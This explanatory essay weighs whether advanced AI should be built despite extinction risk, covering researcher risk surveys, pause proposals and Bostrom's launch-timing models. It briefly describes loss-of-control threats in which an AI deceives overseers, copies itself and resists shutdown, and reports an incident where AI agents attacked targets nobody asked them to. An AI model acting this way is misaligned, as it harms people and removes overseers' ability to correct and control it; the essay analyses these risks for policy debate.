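# Whether to build advanced AI despite its risks, and whether safety-minded developers should lead

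## The question, the parties and the terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of making better ones. A few companies lead that work, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Some of their leaders and employees have said publicly that they think the work has a real chance of killing everyone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given odds of 10 to 25% that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes this remark alongside similar ones from his rivals. Sam Altman called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in 2015, and co-founded OpenAI later that year.

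In September 2026 the warnings became blunter. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had helped train models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. In a thread reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that many of them soften their phrasing for the press. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, backed him up and estimated the risk at ">10% within the next decade" (quoted in Shendruk, *Stop trusting the extinction math*, 2026). The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, also said at least 10% and called that figure "ridiculously high".

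People in the field mostly give one of two reasons for building advanced AI despite its risks. Some say the benefits are large enough to justify a serious risk. Others say somebody will build it regardless, so developers who care about safety should lead. Their opponents favor slowing the work, halting it by international agreement, or abandoning it unilaterally.

### Terms

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Much of the fear about advanced AI is that a superintelligence with slightly wrong aims would be very hard to correct.

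Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the research faster. The idea is old, but Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes it as abstract and futuristic until recently, and plausible now that frontier models can program, do mathematics and work coherently for long stretches. AI companies are starting to pursue it, but Conitzer thinks researchers lack even a clear framework for predicting how it would turn out. The worry for the debate over whether to build advanced AI is that if each generation of models arrives faster than the last, people have less time to notice a mistake before the next model inherits it.

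An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A person's p(doom) is the probability they assign to advanced AI causing such a catastrophe.

Such a catastrophe could happen in several ways. People could lose control of an AI system that deceives its overseers, copies itself and resists shutdown, one of the dangers listed in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). They could also lose control slowly, without a takeover, if companies and governments hand AI one decision after another until no person is in charge. In misuse, a person chooses the harm, for example by using a model to design a biological weapon or cripple a power grid. A small group might also use AI to seize power that nobody else could challenge. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) placed the centralization of power among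 the five most severe harms they expected over five years. Reducing one of these dangers can worsen another, since a careful company that leads AI development might make loss of control less likely but end up with too much power itself.

People use "pause" for three different ways of going slower. Pacing is deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. A halt is stopping the work that makes frontier AI more capable, for a set time or until stated conditions are met. A unilateral pause is one developer stopping that work without waiting for others to agree. By these definitions, the 2023 "pause letter" asked for a halt, because its signers addressed every laboratory at once.

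A safety-minded developer is a company that builds frontier AI and says that reducing catastrophic risk is a main reason for doing so. The term does not imply that the company's conduct matches this stated aim.

### How large people think the risk is

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a widely cited survey from October 2023 by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, collected predictions from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. One version of the key question was about the chance that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer from 1,321 respondents was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers. On a related question, 38% of respondents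 put at least a 10% chance on an outcome as bad as extinction if AI outperformed humans at every task.

Worried people may have been more likely to answer, but the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which ran the survey, gives some reasons to doubt that this matters much. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers, described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and got a 15% response. Among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, the median was also 5%. Different wordings of the question produced medians of 5% or 10%.

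The framing of the questions is more open to criticism. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking in this way promotes the idea of an existential threat. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked over 4,000 researchers an open question about what worried them most about AI and found little sign of existential fear. AI Impacts puts that survey's response rate at 4%. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still name misinformation as the top worry.

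Newer surveys measure other things. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, which is a policy view rather than an estimate of the odds. The panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 risks to have more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030, but a catastrophe could be a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction. The 2023 figure therefore remains the usual reference for what AI researchers at large believe, although it is three years old and the field has changed enormously since.

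Individuals' estimates of the probability of doom cover almost the whole range. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%; Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger, above 95%; and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, at 20%. It also gives the main reasons not to compare them too closely: many people state no time frame, they mean different things by doom, and their answers depend heavily on what they assume about alignment and how governments will respond.

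Two examples show how much this can matter. The same list gives 46% for Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI. In the 2023 post where Christiano gave that number, it was his estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance that most humans would die in that period at 20%. The list gives 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives 50%. Hinton has offered both figures: 50% is his own impression, and 10–20% is his estimate after allowing for colleagues who disagree. The terms of an estimate can also change when someone repeats it. Shendruk, who criticizes such figures for seeming more scientific than they are, restates Hubinger's "within the next decade" as "by 2030".

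Estimates also depend on who is asked. At a public event at Harvard on AI existential risk, the audience's median estimate beforehand was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% for the 2023 researchers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models the 2023 question. Their median answer was 10%, and nine-tenths of the answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower spread than among people. This is weak evidence about the risk, since the models learned from much the same human writing.

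AI Impacts itself recommends treating the researchers' forecasts as rough estimates. The forecasts show that some people who work in AI are worried, but they are too imprecise to establish whether the true risk is 2% or 20%. Some of the arguments for building advanced AI depend on which it is.

### Five positions

- The benefits justify the risk: superintelligence could bring such large gains in health, wealth and length of life that a serious chance of disaster is worth accepting. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book did much to spread the fear of superintelligence, has argued along these lines from the interests of people now alive, who will otherwise die of age or disease.
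- Safety-minded developers should lead: if frontier AI is coming anyway, the companies that take its dangers seriously should be at the front, where they can study the strongest models and influence rivals and lawmakers. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, gives this as a central reason for building frontier models.
- Pace but do not stop: companies and governments should slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, and let progress continue. Amodei has been its most prominent advocate since September 2026.
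- Halt by agreement: governments should stop the work everywhere until there is good reason to think it can go on safely. Yudkowsky is the best-known holder, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* makes the case for coordination among all the relevant companies and governments.
- Stop alone: a company that thinks its work might kill everyone should quit doing it, whatever its competitors do. The activist Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in September 2025 to demand that the company stop.

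A person can hold more than one of these views. Amodei holds two, and many people who want a halt would settle for pacing. The list leaves out those who think the risk is negligible, because they have no serious risk to justify and can favour building AI for the same reasons people favour any useful technology.

### From the 2023 letter to September 2026

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter in which it asked all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. Many experts and business leaders signed. They wanted time to set up oversight and write protocols that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", as quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. The laboratories did not pause, and Musk, who had signed, announced his own AI company that July.

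In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...". It did not commit anyone to slowing down, which may be why rivals were all willing to sign it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely, and strong public support.

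The companies themselves began to consider slowing down in the summer of 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that on 9 July the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. By 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies had signed a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). The count later reached 1,171, and the signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. They wanted the option to slow down but did not yet ask anyone to use it. Berkowitz's *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI said it would slow work on its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity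 concerns.

Coxon resigned on 8 September. Two days later, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the order in which the heads of the companies spoke on Saturday 12 September. Amodei published an essay in the morning calling for slower growth in capabilities, and about an hour later Musk wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed at half past twelve, and in the evening Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

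None of the four endorsed a halt. David Sacks, a former Trump official who objects that slowing down lets adversaries catch up, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) listed competition at home and abroad, the profit motive, and resistance from President Trump as obstacles to a coordinated slowdown.

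### The world's choice and one company's choice

Whether the world should build advanced AI is a separate question from whether a given company should take part if the world is building it. People often confuse the two, which causes much of the disagreement.

The argument from benefits is about the world's choice and, if it works, gives humanity a reason to want superintelligence, whoever builds it. The argument that safety-minded developers should lead is only about a company's choice. It starts from the premise that AI is coming anyway, so it cannot show that AI ought to come. Someone can consistently think that governments should halt AI development immediately and that Anthropic should continue until they do. Another person might, just as consistently, hope for superintelligence but refuse to work on it at a particular company, because that company is reckless or because imposing such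 a risk on strangers seems wrong even if others would do it anyway.

The two questions are connected because a large developer can change what the world does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is an 80% chance that somebody builds superintelligence in the next twenty years, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if they do. The overall risk is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. Then a careful company joins. Its safety work cuts the 20% to 15%, but the money and talent it attracts raise the chance of superintelligence to 90%. The overall risk falls to 13.5%, so joining was a good idea. If its safety work had only cut the 20% to 18%, the overall risk would be 16.2%, slightly worse than if the company had never existed. Anyone who treats the 80% as fixed because superintelligence is "coming anyway" is assuming that the company can't raise it, which is the main way that joining could do harm.

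Several companies also face this choice at once. Conitzer analyses the problem for two parties deciding whether to start recursive self-improvement. Each might prefer that neither start, but start anyway for fear that the other will. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* described their own industry in much the same way, with every company and country under pressure not to slow down alone. An executive in that position can build frontier AI and ask for everyone to be slowed without contradicting himself, but an executive who simply wanted to keep building could say the same thing.

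## The case that the benefits justify a high risk

People who would accept a high risk to get advanced AI usually cite its medical benefits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI "could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years". He also expects much faster economic growth, material abundance and a revival of democracy. The wait for cures matters to him personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

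In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) suggests that superintelligence could go beyond curing diseases and find therapies that return old people to youthful health, for example by regrowing the neurons that Alzheimer's disease destroys. An aligned superintelligence might also protect humanity from dangers other than AI, by helping governments avoid wars or countering new bioweapons. On this view, a world without superintelligence is also dangerous, and will probably become more dangerous as other technologies improve.

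Amodei reports that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now does more of the work of building its successors. This makes rapid scientific discovery by AI more plausible than it was a year ago, but it is much weaker evidence that death rates would soon fall. Even Bostrom doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would lower them quickly, since many new treatments must pass long clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. Amodei's ten years would have to cover discovery, trials and distribution for most major diseases, and he offers the forecast as a belief, not as the result of a calculation.

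In the same year, the incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, weakened the hope that AI will protect people from other dangers. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei fears that a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet within 6–12 months. He still expects the benefits, but he concludes that companies should slow down. Someone can therefore expect enormous benefits and still not know how much risk to accept for them. Bostrom tries to calculate that amount.

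### Risky surgery for a fatal condition

Some writers compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks the comparison fails because people who decline to build superintelligence are not safe, unlike a person who declines to play roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, mostly of age and disease. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom answers that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient has a small chance of dying on any given day but probably has only months left. Surgery carries a much larger risk of immediate death, but if it works, the patient gains many healthy years.

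Bostrom makes the calculation from a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. It gives no weight to the future generations that extinction would prevent, although his earlier work did much to make them a central reason for fearing extinction. In the comments under an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he does not think the person-affecting view is correct overall. He thinks it may be part of a more complicated truth, and that it is useful to see where it leads.

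His simplest model has two options: launch superintelligence now, or never. Let *p* be the probability that launching it kills everyone immediately. Without it, people now alive have about 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, they have about 1,400. Launching raises expected lifespan when

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that *p* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

Bostrom gets the figure of 40 years by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from global life expectancy at birth, about 73, and rounding. The figure of 1,400 years comes from the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, which is between 0.05% and 0.08% a year. A person with a constant 0.07% chance of dying each year would live roughly 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007). Bostrom calls this figure conservative because it assumes that medicine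 stops death rates from rising with age but does nothing about accidents, which cause most deaths among young adults.

The break-even risk stays high even if the figure of 1,400 years is much too optimistic. With 140 years instead, it is 71%. Bostrom also considers a success that adds only 20 years, perhaps because ageing turns out to be hard to treat. People would then have 60 years left, and the break-even risk would be 33%, or 67% if those years were also twice as good as life is now. All of these are far above the 5% that the median AI researcher gave in the 2023 survey.

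The 97% is the break-even point in a simple model, and Bostrom does not recommend taking such a risk. At *p* = 90%, launching gives an expected lifespan of 140 years, compared with 40 without launching, but also a 90% chance that everyone dies. The model leaves out the option to wait, and it values the thousandth year of a life as much as the coming year. When a reader objected to the figure, Bostrom replied that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" based on this model would risk being highly misleading, because the model shows only that launching raises life expectancy up to that level of risk. The paper's more realistic models give lower limits.

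### When waiting pays

A patient can sometimes put off an operation until a better surgeon is available. In the same way, the world could delay superintelligence while researchers make it safer, but people would die in the meantime. Bostrom models the safety progress by assuming that the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year.

Suppose the risk is 20% today and falls by a tenth each year. If the launch is now, a person has an 80% chance of reaching the long life. If it is a year from now, the risk is down to 18%, but the person has a 2.5% chance of dying first, so the chance of reaching the long life is still about 80% (0.975 × 0.82). The best delay is eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, waiting a year raises the chance from 50% to nearly 54%. The best delay is then 9.4 years, which raises the chance to 64%, even though about a fifth of the people now alive would have died by then.

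The general rule follows from setting the derivative of expected lifespan to zero. Write *m*₀ for the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ for the rate afterwards (1/1,400) and *k* for the continuous rate at which the risk falls. Expected lifespan is highest if the launch comes when the risk has dropped to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *k*),

or immediately, if the risk is already lower than that. For a risk that falls by 10% a year, *k* is about 0.105 and the threshold is 19%. Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch: if progress is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, waiting hardly helps. Long delays pay when the risk starts very high and falls slowly but steadily.

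Bostrom then adds three complications cumulatively. The first is a discount of 3% a year, so a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year now. The second is an assumption that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life today. The third is diminishing returns, so ten extra years are worth less to someone who already expects 1,390 than to someone who expects 30. The table gives the best delay in each case.

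| Risk today and its yearly fall | Years of life only | With discounting | Also with better life | Also with diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, falling by 10% | None | None | None | None |
| 20%, falling by 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None | 1.1 years |
| 50%, falling by 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50%, falling by 1% | None | 29.1 years | None | 4.4 years |
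| 80%, falling by 1% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years | 31.7 years |

A reader who rebuilt the model without the complications found one wrong entry in Bostrom's published results. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a delay of 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4.

Discounting matters most because it removes most of the value of the distant centuries but barely reduces the weight of dying soon. If the only choice is to build advanced AI now or never, a 3% discount alone cuts the break-even risk under Bostrom's inputs from 97% to 44%. Doubling the quality of later life raises it to 72%, and his assumption of diminishing returns then lowers it to 61%. Someone who discounts at 3% and expects later life to be no better than life today would therefore reject a 50% risk of everyone dying, while someone who shares all of Bostrom's assumptions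 would accept it.

The risk can also still be high at the best time to launch, the point after which waiting longer would do people now alive more harm than good. With all three complications, a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year is still 21% at that point. If it falls by only 1% a year, it is 48%.

### Fast to the capability, then a pause

The argument so far assumes that the risk falls at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks it would fall fastest just after developers first have a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely. Until then, safety researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which findings will apply to the more capable one. Once the system exists, they can run it under controlled conditions, look for ways it fails and use it to speed up their own work. Progress then slows because researchers make the easiest improvements first.

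In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after the capability exists, 25% for the next year, and 5% a year for the five years after that. A 20% risk would then drop to about 14% in under four months and to 10.5% a year later. Waiting another year would reduce the risk by only about half a percentage point, and about 2.5% of people would die during that year, so the best pause is 1.3 years. Across the eight scenarios he tries, the best pause for a risk that starts at 50% ranges from 3.6 months to 4.1 years.

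This also gives a reason to hurry before pausing, an approach Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the capability is five years away by default, the risk is 20%, and safety work lowers that risk by 10% a year in the meantime. If developers could choose their speed, the best plan would be to reach the capability at once, pause for 1.3 years and then launch, nearly four years before the default date.

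The advice depends on a burst of safety progress that nobody has yet observed, at rates Bostrom assumes for illustration. It also depends on developers being able to stop once they reach the required capability. Bostrom notes that fierce competition leaves the leading developer less room to pause, and the leaders are currently only months apart. A company that hurried to the capability with a rival close behind would have used up the time for cautious work and might then be unable to pause.

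Using test results to decide when to launch can work better than fixing a date in advance. In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and developers test it repeatedly as they make it safer. They launch early if it keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. The tests cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Even with the best policy, the average risk at launch is between 4% and 21%, depending on the scenario. As Bostrom says, the tests are useful only if the people in charge will act on bad results.

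Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. A pause that came too early might look pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. Work could move to less careful companies or countries, or into secret military projects. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could advance suddenly when it ended, leaving people less time to adapt. Enforcement might require a powerful system of control, and a temporary ban could become permanent. He is least worried about a pause in which a leading developer uses some of its lead to work on safety, because that pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up.

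He does not estimate how likely any of these failures is. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that several of them describe a pause that did not work, such as one that let algorithm research continue. Those failures are a reason to design a pause well, and they count against trying only if a well-designed pause is infeasible.

### Who would get the extra years

All of these models give everyone the same long life. Another commenter asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got it. Average life expectancy would then rise by about four and a half hours, and almost no risk would be worth taking. If a tenth of the population got 1,400 years and the rest kept their 40, the break-even risk in the simplest model would be 77%. It would be 25% if one person in a hundred benefited, and 3% if one in a thousand did. Even these averages overstate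 the benefit for most people, because anyone without access would risk their 40 years and gain nothing.

Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor have more reason to want an early launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. If society gives extra weight to the worst-off, as many ethical theories do, the best launch date is therefore earlier. This holds only if the treatments developed with AI reach the worst-off, and Bostrom leaves the question of who benefits outside the scope of his paper. A poor person whose country never receives the treatments has more reason than most to object to the launch.

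The models also include no outcome worse than death. Several commenters raised the possibility that a small group could use an obedient superintelligence to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. A low risk of extinction would not rule this out, because the superintelligence would be aligned in the narrow sense.

### Whether expected lifespan is the right measure

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, thinks most people would find the bargain absurd. In *Full speed ahead!*, he imagines asking an average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He doubts they would accept 95%, 20% or even 1%. This is his guess, not a survey result, but if he is right, the models leave out much of what people want. He also criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent, and thinks at least a solid majority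 of the world's population should agree first.

Another reader objected that the surgery comparison ignores the patient's wishes. Bostrom replied that a patient normally makes the final decision but still benefits from an analysis of the odds. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it also means that a favourable result would not entitle a company to launch.

Others may feel that 70 or so years is enough. Bostrom accepts that this view would make the best delay significantly longer, but he thinks people who hold it are confusing the length of life with the illness and loneliness that now come with old age. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people value staying alive, but weaker evidence that they would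 gamble, since these patients were refusing to give up time they already expected to have.

Bostrom argues that family members' concern for one another roughly cancels out as a reason for an earlier or later launch. A grandparent might want a later launch for the sake of a grandchild, but younger people might want an earlier one for the sake of their parents.

The rate at which extra years lose value matters more. Bostrom sets the strength of diminishing returns at 0.26, a typical estimate from health economics, on a scale where 0 means that every year counts the same. Without discounting, that lowers the break-even risk in the simplest model only from 97% to 93%. At 0.8 it would be 51%, and economists who assume that returns diminish even faster get much lower limits. The health economics estimates come from people thinking about lives of ordinary length, so nobody knows whether they hold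 for lives of 1,400 years.

Even if we valued each person's years correctly, we would still have to decide how to add them up. In a footnote, Bostrom lets *p* stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A commenter noticed that the simplest model then gives the same score to a 97% chance of killing everyone and to a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the plan monstrous. Bostrom replied that killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, and that the plan would lead to very unequal lives. Both points are reasonable, but they are reasons to doubt that expected years of life alone can settle the matter.

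### Slowing ageing without superintelligence

The surgery comparison works only if the patient has no better treatment available. Bostrom agrees that effective anti-ageing medicine from another source would change the answer considerably. He suggests that if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, since most people now alive could still expect to see it. He also models a world in which death rates drop to 1 in 1,400 as soon as the capability exists. In the scenario where the best pause for a starting risk of 50% was 1.3 years, it then grows to 6.3 years, or to almost 15 with a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%.

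A commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a longevity breakthrough is, although he models safety progress in great detail. Bostrom replied, without giving a number, that longevity research has moved slowly so far and that treatments might be too expensive for most of the world. He would welcome faster progress and thinks AI short of superintelligence might help with it, which he counts as another reason to pause late rather than early. Readers also proposed cryonics, which means freezing bodies or brains in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that existing methods preserve enough for revival, but hardly anyone signs up.

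If Amodei is right that AI could cure most major diseases within ten years without becoming superintelligent, the argument for haste is weaker. Far fewer people would die during each further year of waiting, so there would be less reason to accept a high risk to go further. Bostrom points out that nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could still kill people during the delay. But he accepts that if people could become safe both individually and collectively, the person-affecting view would favour developing AI much more slowly.

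## The case for having safety-minded developers at the front

In Bostrom's models, the risk from superintelligence is the same whichever company builds it. People at safety-minded companies think this is an important omission. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to picturing AI development as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He believes developers and governments can change the odds, so he asks how to build AI as well as whether to build it.

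The argument that careful developers should lead has three steps:

1. Several companies and countries can build powerful AI, and they will do so whether or not any one company abstains.
2. How dangerous the AI turns out to be depends on how its developers build it.
3. It is therefore better if some of the developers at the front are the ones who care most about safety.

The third step also requires that a careful company stay careful once it reaches the front, and that its presence not make everyone else so much faster or more reckless that the benefit disappears. Even if both conditions hold, some people doubt that being safer than the competition is a good enough excuse, including Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*.

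### Is it coming anyway?

Anthropic originally set out its reasoning in *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023. The company thought AI might have effects comparable to the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade. It wrote that it might prefer the change to take centuries, but had to prepare for what it expected, not what it hoped for. Amodei now goes further and calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that an authoritarian state would develop advanced AI first.

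There is only indirect evidence for or against the first premise, that AI is coming anyway, because nobody can rerun the last few years without Anthropic. If several companies are months apart, one company's absence is unlikely to prevent superintelligence, but it could delay it. The premise is usually stated as a yes-or-no question about whether AI will arrive, which leaves out when. A company could truthfully say that AI is coming anyway even if its withdrawal would give the world an extra year, and that year might be worth more than anything the company does by staying.

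### How much the builder matters

The second premise is easier to illustrate. Amodei points out that whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on which safeguards its developer chose and how well it tested them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can look inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back if something looks wrong. He also expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. He thinks developers can make the risks "very small" if they make the right choices.

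In 2023 Anthropic was less sure. It thought that making advanced AI safe could turn out to be anything from very easy to impossible, and it planned for three scenarios:

- In the optimistic scenario, catastrophic failures are unlikely whoever builds the AI. Anthropic's choices then matter much less, and it might turn to helping governments with other problems.
- In the intermediate scenario, safety is hard but achievable, and Anthropic's main job is to find safe ways of training powerful AI and spread them.
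- In the pessimistic scenario, no known technique can prevent disaster. Anthropic's job is then to collect the evidence for this and sound the alarm, so that the world can prevent the development of dangerous AI.

The argument for leading is strongest in the middle scenario, where safety is difficult but achievable. If safety is easy, it hardly matters who is first, and if it is impossible, a careful company at the front will fail like any other. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, takes much the same view in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). He thinks Anthropic looks great to anyone who believes the problems are difficult but within reach of its methods. To anyone who believes the problems are well beyond those methods, he thinks the outlook is grim for everyone.

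In 2023, a reader asked how likely the middle scenario was. An Anthropic employee replied that colleagues' views, on average, were close to treating all the possibilities as equally likely. The employee added that anyone who gave the pessimistic scenario a one-in-three chance should find that "absolutely terrifying".

The difficulty of alignment is a factual question, but developers may not learn the answer in time to act on it. In *Core Views*, Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until someone had built very powerful AI. Amodei promises that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise can only help if the evidence appears before the disaster and the people reading it are willing to believe it.

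### Working on the newest models

The oldest reason for staying near the front is that safety researchers need the newest models. Anthropic argued in *Core Views* that scientists and engineers rarely make fast progress without close contact with what they study. It did not think small models behaved enough like large ones to replace them in this research. Some problems, such as the ability to deceive people successfully, might appear only when AI is very advanced.

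Some safety methods also need capable models. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic developed, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a set of written principles. In debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question so that a human judge can spot the errors. Weak models do both poorly. If large models turn out to be dangerous, somebody will need compelling evidence to persuade the rest of the world, which is hard to get without a large model to examine.

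All this depends on researchers being unable to learn the same things from models some way behind the frontier. They can largely settle whether that is true by checking how often a safety method that worked on an older model failed on a newer one, and how often a newer model had dangerous behaviors that nobody could have found in its predecessors.

Even if the premise is true, it only requires being near the front. One reader of *Core Views* recalled an Anthropic employee saying that the company wanted to be close enough for its research to be relevant, but not at the very front, where it would speed up the race. Outsiders can also study frontier models without building any. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outside safety assessors with employee-like access to an AI company. If every leading company let them do research there, researchers would have less need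 for a safety-minded company that trains its own models. The case for such a company is stronger if careless companies would keep outsiders out, which they might.

Frontier models are also expensive to train, so the company needs investors and customers, and its products put pressure on rivals. Another reader asked why Anthropic had to release its chatbot, Claude, at all, when this seemed likely only to intensify competition. Anthropic admitted the general problem in *Core Views*. It wanted to avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, but thought too much caution would leave careful researchers working on systems far behind the frontier.

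Language models could barely add three-digit numbers until, with slightly more scale, their accuracy suddenly jumped to 80%. Surprises like this were part of Anthropic's reason for studying larger models, but a commenter on the same document thought they were a reason to stop scaling until researchers could explain how abilities had emerged between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The commenter argued that a company that could not understand its current models was unlikely to understand the next ones. This seems right as advice to the world, but less clearly right as advice to one company if its rivals will train the larger models regardless. The case for access therefore depends heavily on the first premise.

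### The race to the top

A company that made only its own models safe would leave the rest of the industry as dangerous as before. Amodei writes that Anthropic's founders wanted to reduce the risk from everyone's models, and expected to do so through a "race to the top," in which competition pushes rivals to copy good safety practices. He gives three ways this could happen. Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Responsible practices attract the best staff, so other companies have to match those practices. And publishing detailed analyses of the risks helps the public oversee the whole industry.

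Amodei's example of the second is about hiring. He says many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, which he calls X. He asks each new recruit to tell the companies they turned down that they "chose Anthropic because of X". After a few candidates have done so, he reports, the other companies almost always become much more interested in X. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. He compares this pressure to Adam Smith's invisible hand because it works even if no rival cares about safety.

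Leading by example reduces the danger only if rivals want what a good reputation wins, and if the practices they copy make AI safer rather than merely look responsible. The record of what companies did and when can settle much of this, though it is harder to show that they would not have done it anyway. The hiring story is Amodei's own account of a practice he started, and he has an obvious interest in believing it. It is plausible for practices that job candidates can see and rivals can copy with little sacrifice. It is less plausible for the most important practices, because a company might well prefer losing a few recruits to holding back its best model for six months.

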